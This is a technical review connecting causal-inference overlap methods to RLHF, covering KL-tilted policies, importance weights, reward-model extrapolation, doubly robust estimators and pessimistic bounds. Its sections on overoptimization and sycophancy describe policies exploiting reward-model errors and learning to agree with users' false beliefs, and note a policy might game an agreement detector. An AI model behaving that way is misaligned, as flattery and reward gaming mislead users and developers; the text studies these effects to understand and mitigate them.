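In the earlier example, the three responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Here the reference policy is also the data policy. At $\beta=1$ the tilt multiplies these probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, giving 0.70, 0.788 and 0.074. Dividing by their sum of 1.562 gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The last column of the table estimates how many responses from the tilted policy would be as informative about its value as 1,000 responses from the data policy. A common estimate, used here, is 1,000 divided by the average squared importance weight.

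| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | Weight on C | Effective size of 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 4.7 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 16.1 | 248 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 83.4 | 14 |

At $\beta=0.2$, the data are nearly as uninformative as they would be about a policy that always answers C. In general, if all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, no response's weight relative to the reference policy can exceed $e^{2B/\beta}$ (*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, 2026). With a reward range of 2, as in the example, this limit is 7.4 at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.2$ it is about 22,000, which has no effect because C's weight cannot exceed 100.

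This limit doesn't depend on the length of the response, even though the weight is a product over tokens. A trained model only approximates the optimum, so its weights can exceed the limit.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error in a policy's estimated reward by the reward model's root mean squared error on its training distribution, multiplied by a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the square root of the average squared importance weight, which is 1.2 at $\beta=1$ and 8.3 at $\beta=0.2$ in the example. If the reward model's root mean squared error is 0.1, the estimate can be off by at most 0.12 at $\beta=1$ and 0.83 at $\beta=0.2$. Penalties stronger than KL can control the coefficient more directly.

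### When another model wrote the data

All these limits compare the trained policy with the reference policy. The weight that matters for the preference data is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)}=\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\mu(y)},$$

and the KL penalty controls only the first factor. In Kennedy's method the second factor does not exist, because the intervention starts from the same propensities that produced the data.

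Suppose the pairs still come from the old data policy, which gives C 1 percent of the time, but the developer fine-tunes a newer model that gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. At $\beta=1$ the optimum gives C 65 percent of the time. The weight on C is a harmless 2.2 relative to the reference policy but 65 relative to the data, so 1,000 responses have an effective sample size of only about 24. Raising $\beta$ cannot solve this, because even an infinite penalty, which would keep the model exactly at the reference policy, leaves a weight of 30. If the old model could never produce C, the overlap violation would be structural, and the KL penalty would not reveal it.

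Tang, Chen and He acknowledge that preference data often come from earlier models or a mixture of several. However, they use the same symbol for the policy that generated the data and the reference policy in the KL penalty. Their analysis therefore covers a mixture only if the penalty uses that same mixture as its reference, but developers usually use a single fine-tuned model.

A developer can recover part of the guarantee by adding labelled responses from the reference model. If these make up a tenth of the responses to every prompt, then $\mu(y)\ge 0.1\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for every response, and the second factor is at most 10. Tang, Chen and He likewise recommend collecting preference data closer to the policy in training.

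The prompts can differ between the labelled data and real use as well. If one kind of prompt makes up 1 percent of the labelled data and 10 percent of real use, the coverage coefficient rises by a factor of about 1.35 even if the policy has not changed. The KL penalty does not affect this factor, since it only compares responses to the same prompt.

### Clipping the penalty

Developers usually estimate the KL penalty by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from the current policy. Many clip each logarithm to $[-\tau, \tau]$ so that rare extreme values don't dominate the average. Tang, Chen and He show that clipping reduces noise but biases the estimated objective, and that more prompts and responses cannot remove this bias. The bias is at most $\beta$ times the average amount by which clipping changes the logarithm.

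Capping importance weights reduces how much rare responses count in a policy's favor, whereas clipping the penalty favors rare responses by limiting how heavily they are penalized. In the original three-response example with $\beta=1$ and $\tau=1$, once C is more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy, each additional unit of probability on C adds 2 to the expected reward but only 1 to the penalty. The clipped objective is then highest for policies that give B about 11 percent of the time and C between 64 and 89 percent. Under the exact penalty, the optimal policy gives C less than 5 percent of the time. A threshold above 4.6 would not change this exact-penalty optimum, since C can never become more than 100 times as likely and $\log 100\approx4.6$.

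Tang, Chen and He recommend a threshold that rises with the amount of data. At 95 percent confidence, their formula would clip about 4.4 percent of the logarithms for 10,000 prompts with four responses each, and 0.44 percent for a million prompts. The rule resembles Dorn's shrinking threshold in this respect. But they derived it by bounding the error in measuring a given policy, and it does not ensure that training on the clipped objective ends near $\pi^*$.

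### Is the tilted policy the goal?

In social policy, an incremental intervention can be what researchers actually want to study, because many programmes only shift the probability of treatment. For example, help with transport costs makes people more likely to attend counselling, and no available programme may be able to do more. This argument does not apply to language models, because a developer can train a model to give one answer nearly every time, so the case for the tilted policy has to rest on the value of the reference policy itself.

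That value depends on the task. If A, B and C are three styles of poem, the developer may want a mixture. If C is the correct answer to a medical question, a model that gives it only 5 percent of the time is bad, and the tilt can only serve as a technical device.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) offers a more general defence, treating $\pi^*$ as the result of a Bayesian update with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. On this reading, the tilted policy is the correct posterior given the reward. The analogy has one important weakness. A Bayesian who keeps receiving evidence that C is best becomes increasingly certain of it, but at $\beta=1$ the KL-penalized optimum gives C 4.7 percent of the time whether a thousand labels or a billion support its reward.

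If the tilt is only a device, it should weaken as the data improve. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) takes this approach to learning when to deliver health interventions. Tilting toward the observed policy steadies the weights but causes what the paper calls "estimand drift". The amount of tilting is set to minimize an estimate of the mean squared error, so larger samples generally need less of it. A developer who cares only about reward could lower $\beta$ for the same reason. With 100,000 responses in the original example, the effective sample at $\beta=0.2$ is about 1,400, twice what 1,000 responses provide at $\beta=1$. Keeping $\beta$ at 1 would forgo 1.4 points of reward however many responses were collected.

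Lowering $\beta$ cannot fix a structural violation of overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the best response that the reference policy can give. Similarly, as $\delta$ grows without limit, Kennedy's intervention comes to treat everyone except people who could never have received the treatment.

Misjudging the goal can also hurt in the other direction. Suppose the developer's real goal is the penalized reward at $\beta=1$. A policy's loss then equals its KL divergence from $\pi^*$, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also shows. Training at $\beta=0.2$ instead would lose 2.2 points, more than the difference in reward between A and C.

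DPO makes the same choice less visibly. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected response 100 times as often as the preferred one, and training has reduced this to ten times. At $\beta=1$, DPO then implies that the preferred response would win 91 percent of comparisons, and the pair's gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.09. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction", because the model still gives the rejected response more often. But if people do prefer the preferred response 91 percent of the time, the KL-penalized optimum has this same ten-to-one ratio.

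## Predicting rewards for responses outside the data

A developer can also keep the original objective and use a model to predict what the data do not contain. Statisticians call this outcome regression. The analyst fits a model $\hat m_a(x)$ of the average outcome of treatment $a$ among patients with characteristics $x$, predicts both outcomes for every patient and averages the differences:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\{\hat m_1(X_i)-\hat m_0(X_i)\big\}.$$

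The estimand is still the average effect over everyone, including patients whom doctors almost never treat. The formula doesn't use propensity scores, so it has no weights that can become large. But for kinds of patients who almost never received the treatment, the prediction depends on data from other kinds of patients and on the model's functional form.

In fine-tuning, the reward model is the outcome regression. It learns from labelled responses and predicts the reward of any response the policy might write. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) describes reinforcement learning against a reward model as a version of outcome modelling. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) calls the approach the direct method. The developer only has to sample from the new policy,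 without calculating the probability of any response, but the estimate will be biased if the reward model is.

### Extrapolating along a curve

An ordinary regression makes it hard to see how much of an estimate is extrapolation. In *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap*, Orihara, Komukai and Li (2026) propose polynomial approximation and extrapolation to the target (PET), which extrapolates along a single curve. They weight patients by $\{e(x)(1-e(x))\}^b$. At $b=1$ these are overlap weights, and at $b=0$ all patients count equally, so the estimand is the average effect over all patients. The analyst estimates the effect at 50 values of $b$ well above zero, where the weights are stable, fits a polynomial to the estimates and reads off its value at $b=0$.

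PET assumes that a low-degree polynomial describes the curve down to $b=0$. This is reasonable in the invented catheterization example, where half the patients had a 50 percent chance of the procedure and the other half a 5 percent chance. The average effect was −3.0 points over everyone but +1.8 with overlap weights. With unlimited data, a straight line fitted between $b=0.44$ and $b=0.99$ gives −2.3 at $b=0$, and a quadratic gives −3.2.

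If the second group's chance of treatment is 1 in 10,000 instead of 5 percent, the true average is still −3.0, but the straight line gives +3.5. The second group has almost no weight in the fitted range, so the curve is nearly flat there and drops steeply only when $b$ is close to zero. If the chance is exactly zero, these patients have no weight at any $b$ above zero, and the method can at best recover the average over everyone else.

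Orihara and colleagues simulated a study with limited overlap, a true average effect of 0.75 and effects that varied from person to person. These are the results for 2,000 people, over 2,000 repetitions:

| Method | Bias | Typical (root mean squared) error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weights | 0.19 | 0.81 | 65% |
| Overlap weights | 0.37 | 0.38 | 11% |
| Trimming | 0.42 | 0.44 | 13% |
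| PET | 0.09 | 0.44 | 92% |
| Doubly robust | 0.01 | 0.30 | 88% |
| Doubly robust PET | 0.02 | 0.24 | 91% |

Plain PET has a larger typical error than overlap weights, but its confidence intervals usually contain the true average, while those from overlap weights rarely do. The outcome model in the last two rows, which had the correct form, reduced the error more than the polynomial did.

In the catheterization data, PET estimates an increase in mortality of 5.5 points, compared with 5.3 from inverse probability weights, and PET's interval is about 7 percent shorter. The degree of the polynomial barely changes the estimate, probably because the effect varies little between patients. The degree matters more in a second dataset, on smoking and lung capacity among 439 people aged 9 to 19, of whom 65 smoked. The estimated effect is −0.08 litres with a straight line, −0.13 with a quadratic, −0.18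 with a cubic and −0.20 with a fourth-degree polynomial. All four intervals include zero. Orihara and colleagues had excluded children under nine because none of them smoked, which is a structural violation of overlap.

### Positivity over features

Almost every response a language model writes is new, so a reward model always has to extrapolate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar start from the textbook condition that every prompt could have appeared with every pair of responses, which no dataset comes close to satisfying. They replace it with two assumptions about features of the text, such as its topic, truthfulness or length:

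- Latent sufficiency means that the reward depends on the prompt and response only through these features.
- Latent positivity means that every combination of features, for the prompt and both responses, has some probability of appearing in the data.

If labels are also unconfounded, the average label for a new comparison equals the average label for observed comparisons with the same features. This makes the problem far smaller, because ten yes-or-no features can describe a response in only 1,024 ways.

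But nobody has a list of the features that matter, so the reward model has to learn them from the same data. If two features nearly always occur together, it may attribute the reward to the wrong one. For example, complete answers are rarely concise, so the data may contain little evidence of how much people would like an answer that is both.

#### Two features that rise together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, which scores responses from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second, and labelled pairs of responses accordingly. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs that varied in how strongly the difference in truthfulness between the two responses correlated with the difference in instruction following. They trained the reward models on only the text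 and the labels, then tested them on one set that resembled the training data and another that contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Training correlation | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Only pairs in which the two features disagree show how much each feature counts. If the differences follow a normal distribution, these make up half the pairs at zero correlation but only 14 percent at a correlation of 0.9. This is a practical violation of overlap, so more data would help. The shifted pairs are also inherently harder because the two features partly cancel, which probably explains the five-point gap in the first row. The further fall of 6.7 points is due to poor overlap.

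Accuracy on similar pairs falls by less than two points, so a developer who tests the reward model only on held-out data of the same kind would hardly notice the problem. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

#### When the labeller's goal determines the prompt

The second experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset with two parts. In one, people wrote ordinary requests and judged which response was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and judged which response was less harmful. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as which response to a provocative prompt was more helpful. These labels let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the type of prompt matched the labeller's goal and test on mismatched combinations.

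They compared three reward models. The base model received the goal as an extra input. The two-headed model learned one shared representation of the text, with a separate output for each goal. The adversarial model added a network trained to predict the goal from the representation, and training penalized representations that made the goal easy to predict.

| Training prompts that match the goal | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
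|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With no mismatched examples, all three models score below 55 percent, where guessing would score 50, and the adversarial model does worst. With 10 percent mismatched examples, the adversarial model beats the base model by 3.0 points. However, it leads by 3.7 points even when matched and mismatched examples are balanced, so most of that gain is not specific to poor overlap. Comparing it with the two-headed model isolates the effect of the adversarial part, which adds 0.8 points when 50 percent of the examples are matched, 2.7 at 80 percent and 2.6 at 90 percent. A better architecture therefore helps a model learn from a few mismatched examples, but the model still needs those examples.

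### Why optimization makes prediction errors worse

When an analyst averages predictions over a fixed group of patients, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but training a policy favours responses whose rewards the reward model overestimates. Suppose that the prediction errors across the reference policy's responses average zero, follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ and are independent of the true rewards. Reweighting the reference policy by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, then raises the average error from zero to $s^2/\beta$. With $s=0.5$, the reward model overestimates the new policy's average reward by 0.25 at $\beta=1$ and by 2.5 at $\beta=0.1$.

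In this case the true reward still rises, but by less than predicted. It can fall if the overestimated responses are bad. In the three-response example, suppose the reward model gives the rare response C a reward of 2 when its true reward is −2, and is right about A and B.

| β | Probability of C | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.44 | 0.35 |
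| 1 | 5% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 1.83 | −1.51 |

At first the policy improves because B replaces A. As the penalty weakens further, C takes over and the true reward collapses, while the predicted reward keeps rising.

Researchers call this pattern overoptimization. In 2023 Gao and colleagues made it much cheaper to study by replacing human labellers with a large "gold" reward model. They trained a smaller model to imitate the gold one, trained policies against the smaller model, and used the gold model's score as the true score.

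Later work treats overoptimization as a shift between two distributions of responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a reward model trained on the starting policy's responses converges to the best fit for those responses. If the model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the current policy's responses have a different best fit, which even unlimited data from the starting policy would not supply. The paper's method periodically retrains the reward model, weighting each old comparison by the importance weights of both its responses. It needs no new labels, and it outperformed standard reinforcement learning, DPO and WPO on Reddit summaries and a chat task. Its error bound is proportional to the largest weight, so the guarantee is weakest when the policy has moved furthest from the data.

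### How tilting amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for what optimization does to any measurable behaviour. Let $g(y)$ measure the behaviour in response $y$ and let $\hat r$ be the learned reward. Under the KL-penalized optimum, the average of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g\,e^{\hat r/\beta}]/Z$, where $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{\hat r/\beta}]$. Subtracting the average under the reference policy gives

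$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\;e^{\hat r/\beta}\big).$$

Training therefore makes a behaviour more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward among the reference policy's responses. If $g$ is the true reward, the same formula describes overoptimization. In the last row of the table above, the covariance is negative.

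Shapira and colleagues apply the formula to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose the reference policy agrees 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing response has a learned reward 0.5 higher than every correction. The optimal policy then agrees 29 percent of the time at $\beta=1$ and 97 percent at $\beta=0.1$.

When the penalty is strong, the difference in average reward between agreeing responses and corrections determines whether agreement rises or falls. When it is weak, a few extreme rewards can reverse the result. Suppose corrections always have a reward of 1, while 99 percent of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the rest have a reward of 3. Agreement then falls from 20 to 10 percent at $\beta=1$ but rises to 98 percent at $\beta=0.2$. A developer who tested only $\beta=1$ would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

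To measure how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and decreased on the others. They used system instructions to produce the 128 responses per prompt, so the 30 to 40 percent figure may not hold for responses generated without those instructions.

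Sycophancy of this kind can arise even when overlap is good. If labellers reward agreement, a reward model with complete coverage and unlimited data will learn to reward it too, and will predict their labels correctly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses, just large enough to keep agreement at the reference policy's rate. In the example with a constant gap, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty changes the objective by design, and applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy might learn to exploit.

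### Using the data to correct the model

For the value of a target policy $\pi$, the doubly robust estimator from the catheterization study becomes

$$\hat V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\hat\mu(y_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(y_i)\big),$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the estimated data policy and $r_i$ the observed reward of response $y_i$. The first term is the direct method. The second measures how wrong the predictions were on the data and reweights those errors to match the target policy.

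If both models were fitted on separate data, the bias is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left(1-\frac{\mu(y)}{\hat\mu(y)}\right)\big(\hat r(y)-r(y)\big).$$

Each term in the bias multiplies an error in the estimated data policy by an error in the reward model. The bias is zero if either model is exactly right, even if the other is wrong. If both are slightly wrong, the product of their errors is small.

The correction also reduces noise when the data contain a few relevant responses. In the three-response example, suppose the reward model predicts 1.5 for C instead of 2, and the data consist of 100 responses. The estimate for the policy "always C" then has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for plain importance weighting, because the weight of 100 multiplies an error of 0.5 rather than a reward of 2.

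In 37 percent of such datasets C never appears, so there is no data to correct the reward model's error and the estimate is 1.5. If the data policy can never produce C, this happens in every dataset. Setting $\mu(y)=0$ in the bias formula makes the bracket equal to 1, so the reward model's whole error remains. Knowing the data policy exactly does not prevent this. Orihara and colleagues make a similar point about doubly robust PET, which tolerates an error in one of its two models but not a polynomial of the wrong shape.

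The weights can be smaller when the labels have a certain structure. Bhargava and colleagues consider data in which people rank several responses. The ranking depends on which responses people saw, not on the order in which the old model listed them, so the weights can compare the probabilities of sets instead of ordered lists. In simulations with seven possible responses to each prompt, the doubly robust estimator with these weights was the most accurate, followed by the ordinary doubly robust estimator.

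### Training with the doubly robust estimate

Lin and colleagues trained a language model to maximize such an estimate. Their data were single texts with numerical ratings from randomly assigned readers, rather than pairs. On social media comments rated for hate speech, the doubly robust method had an estimated reward of 0.245, compared with 0.244 for the outcome model alone, 0.230 for weighting alone and 0.219 for ordinary fine-tuning. The second task was to write texts that increase support for Hong Kong's protesters, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Weighting alone did best, with 26.0, followed by the doubly robust method with 25.2, ordinary fine-tuning with 24.5 and the outcome model alone with 22.3. These scores come from the doubly robust estimate, but comparisons judged by GPT-4 gave similar results.

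To test robustness, Lin and colleagues trained the outcome models on the Hong Kong ratings with the sign reversed. The method that relied on the outcome model alone got significantly worse, while the doubly robust method improved somewhat. Neither the theory nor the paper explains the improvement.

Lin and colleagues consider limited overlap unlikely to be a problem in practice because developers usually fine-tune on similar text first, but this seems too optimistic. If readers are assigned texts at random from a fixed collection, any text outside the collection has zero probability of being assigned, and a language model mostly writes such texts. In their experiments, they replaced the known probabilities with those from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the collection. This gives new texts a positive probability in the calculations, but no reader has rated those texts.

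#### Pairs of responses

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extend the method to preference pairs. Their objective is the probability that people prefer the trained policy's response to the reference policy's. Let $\hat g(y,y')$ be the predicted probability that $y$ beats $y'$, and let $L=1$ if the first response in a pair won and 0 if it lost. Each pair contributes

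$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_a)\big]+\frac12\left(\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\hat\mu(y_1)}-\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\hat\mu(y_2)}\right)\big(L-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big).$$

They assume that the data came from the reference policy. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, their bound on the shortfall in reward contains the product of the data policy error and the reward model error. The corresponding bound for reinforcement learning contains only the reward error, and the one for DPO contains only the policy error. If both errors are 0.1, their product is 0.01. These results require the importance weights to be bounded above.

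Xu and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews, where the true preference probability was 0.681. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the data policy with a model that had not been fine-tuned on reviews, or both. As the theory predicted, the estimator remained accurate after either replacement alone, given at least a moderate amount of data, but not after both.

They then trained models to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the results. The doubly robust method won between 57.5 and 98.5 percent of comparisons with each of seven alternatives to standard DPO. It won 98.5 percent against identity preference optimization (IPO), which has the same objective with unlimited data, so that difference must come from estimation or tuning. In a dialogue task, the doubly robust method won 57 percent of comparisons with reinforcement learning that used the same preference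 model, and performed about as well as DPO.

The implementation caps the importance weights for stability, which weakens the correction for rare responses. In the earlier example, a cap of 10 would leave a tenth of the correction for C, and the estimate for "always C" would average 1.55 instead of 2. The objective also differs from KL-penalized reward. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy would give C 1.4 percent of the time instead of 4.7 percent, because a probability of winning varies less than a reward.

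#### Correcting an AI judge

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the same idea when an AI judge labels most of the pairs and people label a few. Their debiased DPO computes the ordinary loss on the AI-labelled pairs and subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big\{\ell_i(\text{AI label})-\ell_i(\text{human label})\big\}.$$

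The sum runs over the human-labelled pairs, which the AI judge also labels, and $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$. If a different model wrote the human-labelled responses, the weight $w_i$ adjusts for this and is the product of the two responses' importance weights. The method performed nearly as well as training on clean labels across tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) applies related methods to ranking language models.

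The product of weights can be large. Suppose people labelled responses from the original data policy, and the AI judge labelled responses from the newer model in the earlier example, which gives B and C 30 percent of the time each. A human-labelled comparison of B with C then has a weight of 31. If the human data contain no C, the sum has no term for it, and training uses the judge's assessment of C without correction.

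### What more data can settle

Predicting rewards does not change the stated objective. If the overlap violation is practical and the reward model can represent the true rewards, enough data will lead to the best policy. If the model cannot represent them, its errors depend on which responses the data policy favoured. If the violation is structural, even unlimited data leads to the policy that is best under the model's extrapolation.

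For this reason, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prefer changing how developers collect data to relying on better architectures. They suggest generating pairs of responses that differ in a single feature. When a response such as C is missing from the data, a few well-chosen labels can be enough to choose between possible values of its reward. If C's true reward is 2, C beats B 73 percent of the time, and if it is −2, C wins 5 percent of the time. A developer who collected five human comparisons of C with B, and accepted the higher value if C won at least two, would choose correctly 98 percent of the time whichever value is true. If the developer cannot collect these comparisons, planning for the lower value is still possible.

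## Bounds, pessimism and chi-squared preference optimization

A reward model predicts a single reward for a response that is not in the data. A more cautious approach, partial identification, gives a range that must contain the true reward. A developer can then choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward instead of the highest predicted reward.

### Best and worst cases

Around 1990 the economist Charles Manski worked out the simplest bounds of this kind. Each patient's record shows the outcome of the treatment the patient received. The analyst fills in the other outcome twice, first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. If the outcome is survival, the missing value is either 0 or 1, so the range for the average effect is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. But the bounds hold even if nobody measured why doctors treated some patients and not others.

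With unconfoundedness the range can be much narrower, because similar patients supply most of the missing outcomes. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, use worst cases only for patients with extreme propensities. Let $m_1(x)$ and $m_0(x)$ be the average outcomes with and without treatment, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any threshold $c$ up to one half, define

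$$\psi(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[m_1(X)\,\mathbf 1\{e(X)>c\}-m_0(X)\,\mathbf 1\{e(X)<1-c\}\big].$$

The average effect over everyone then lies between $\psi(c)-P(e(X)\ge 1-c)$ and $\psi(c)+P(e(X)\le c)$. Patients with very low propensities still provide plenty of evidence about outcomes without treatment. Only their outcomes with treatment are missing, and setting these to 0 or 1 gives the two ends of the range. The width of the range is the share of patients with $e(X)\le c$ or $e(X)\ge 1-c$.

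In the catheterization data, a threshold of 0.1 would give a range about 18 points wide, which is too wide to be very useful. A lower threshold narrows the range but brings back large weights, which make its ends harder to estimate. Susmann and colleagues tried thresholds from one in a million to 0.1 and widened the confidence intervals to allow for picking the narrowest. They found an increase in 30-day mortality of 3 to 10 points. This interval is for all the patients, including those with extreme propensities, and the only assumption about that group's outcomes is that each patient would have lived or died.

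An ordinary doubly robust interval covered every possible effect, from −100 to +100 points, because a few patients had enormous weights. That comparison overstates the advantage of the bounds, since Dorn's doubly robust method with capped weights gave 2.6 to 9.6 points for the same patients. The bounds give an interval as wide as Dorn's, but they would remain valid if some patients could never have had a catheter.

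Simulations show a similar trade-off. About a tenth of the simulated people had extreme propensities, and the true effect was 23 points. With 1,000 people, the bounds detected an effect every time and the doubly robust method only 57 percent of the time. With 100 people, the doubly robust method detected one 51 percent of the time and the bounds about 34 percent.

Lee and Weidner (2026), in *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations*, develop bounds between Manski's, which use each patient alone, and inverse probability weighting, which needs enough similar patients to estimate a propensity. In a simple version, the analyst forms small groups of patients with the same characteristics. If anyone in a group received the treatment, the analyst uses the treated outcome for the whole group, and assumes worst cases only for groups in which nobody did. With a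 50 percent chance of treatment, pairs reduce the share of missing treated outcomes from 50 to 25 percent. With a 5 percent chance, even groups of ten leave 60 percent missing. Few patients match exactly on many characteristics, so the analyst has to group similar ones. Lee and Weidner give no formal account of the error this adds.

### How irregular would the outcomes have to be?

Worst-case bounds do not use the fact that similar patients usually have similar outcomes. Ma and colleagues use this fact without assuming a particular outcome model. They assume that the average outcome under a given treatment changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between patients' characteristics. The analyst then raises $L$ until the conclusion no longer holds, and judges whether average outcomes could plausibly change that quickly.

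Suppose a treatment lowers mortality by 4 points among patients under 80. A tenth of all patients are older, with an average age of 85, and never receive it. Their mortality is 40 percent, while treated patients aged 80 have a mortality of 36 percent. If mortality under treatment can rise by at most $L$ points per year of age, the treatment's effect on the older patients' mortality is at most $-4+5L$ points, and the average effect over all patients is at most $-4+0.5L$. The average benefit would disappear only if mortality under treatment rose by 8 points a year after 80. If it rises by one point a year among younger patients, the finding of a benefit looks safe.

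Ma and colleagues assume the worst case only for patients outside the overlap region, and use standard methods for the rest. To suggest plausible values of $L$, they measure how steeply a fitted outcome model changes between pairs of patients inside the overlap region. In their simulated example, setting $L$ to the 80th percentile of these slopes could understate the uncertainty, while the 95th gave reliable coverage. Still, outcomes may change more steeply outside the region than these slopes suggest.

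They tested the method on an experiment in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. From 539 participants they created observational datasets with poor overlap, giving extreme propensities to people with unusually large or small estimated effects. This is a hard case for trimming because it drops the people whose estimated effects differ most from the rest. Over 100 repetitions, coverage of the trimmed intervals fell sharply as overlap got worse. The smoothness-based intervals contained the effect among the dropped people every time, which suggests they were wider than necessary. Adding the two intervals together gave valid coverage for the whole population, and the resulting interval was still much narrower than one based on the worst case for everyone.

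### A lower bound as a learning rule

Bounds alone do not select a policy. In the three-response example, suppose the data contain only A and B, with rewards of 0 and 1, and C's reward could be anything from −2 to 2. A policy that gives B 90 percent of the time and C 10 percent has an expected reward between 0.7 and 1.1, while "always C" has one between −2 and 2. Replacing B with C more often raises the upper bound and reduces the lower bound. Pessimism means choosing the policy with the highest lower bound, which here is "always B".

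Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, apply the same rule when the problem is noise and every action has some chance of appearing. They choose the policy that maximizes

$$\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi),$$

where $\hat V(\pi)$ is a doubly robust estimate of the policy's value. The penalty $R(\pi)$ is large enough that, with high probability, no policy's estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. When this holds, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, for any comparison policy $\pi$,

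$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi)\;\ge\;V(\pi)-2R(\pi).$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle one holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound. The shortfall against $\pi$ is therefore at most $2R(\pi)$, which depends only on how well the data cover $\pi$. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead would give a limit of $R(\pi)+R(\hat\pi)$. The second term can be huge, because this choice favours policies with large errors.

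We now return to the original example, in which C makes up 1 percent of the data and is worth 2. Suppose each response in the data gets a rating equal to its true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty is two standard errors, and the table uses the average number of times each response appears.

| Responses in the data | Lower bound for "always B" | Lower bound for "always C" | Choice |
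|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 − 0.37 = 0.63 | 2 − 2 = 0 | B |
| 1,000 | 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 | 2 − 0.63 = 1.37 | C |

C moves ahead at about 265 responses. Adding a constant to every reward would not change these choices, but it can change how policies rank under capped importance weights.

A penalty of two standard errors is too small when there are many policies. If fifty estimates have independent errors, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one is more than two standard errors too high. With 3.3 standard errors, the chance falls to 2.4 percent. Jin and colleagues therefore use a penalty that grows with both the estimated standard error and the complexity of the policy class.

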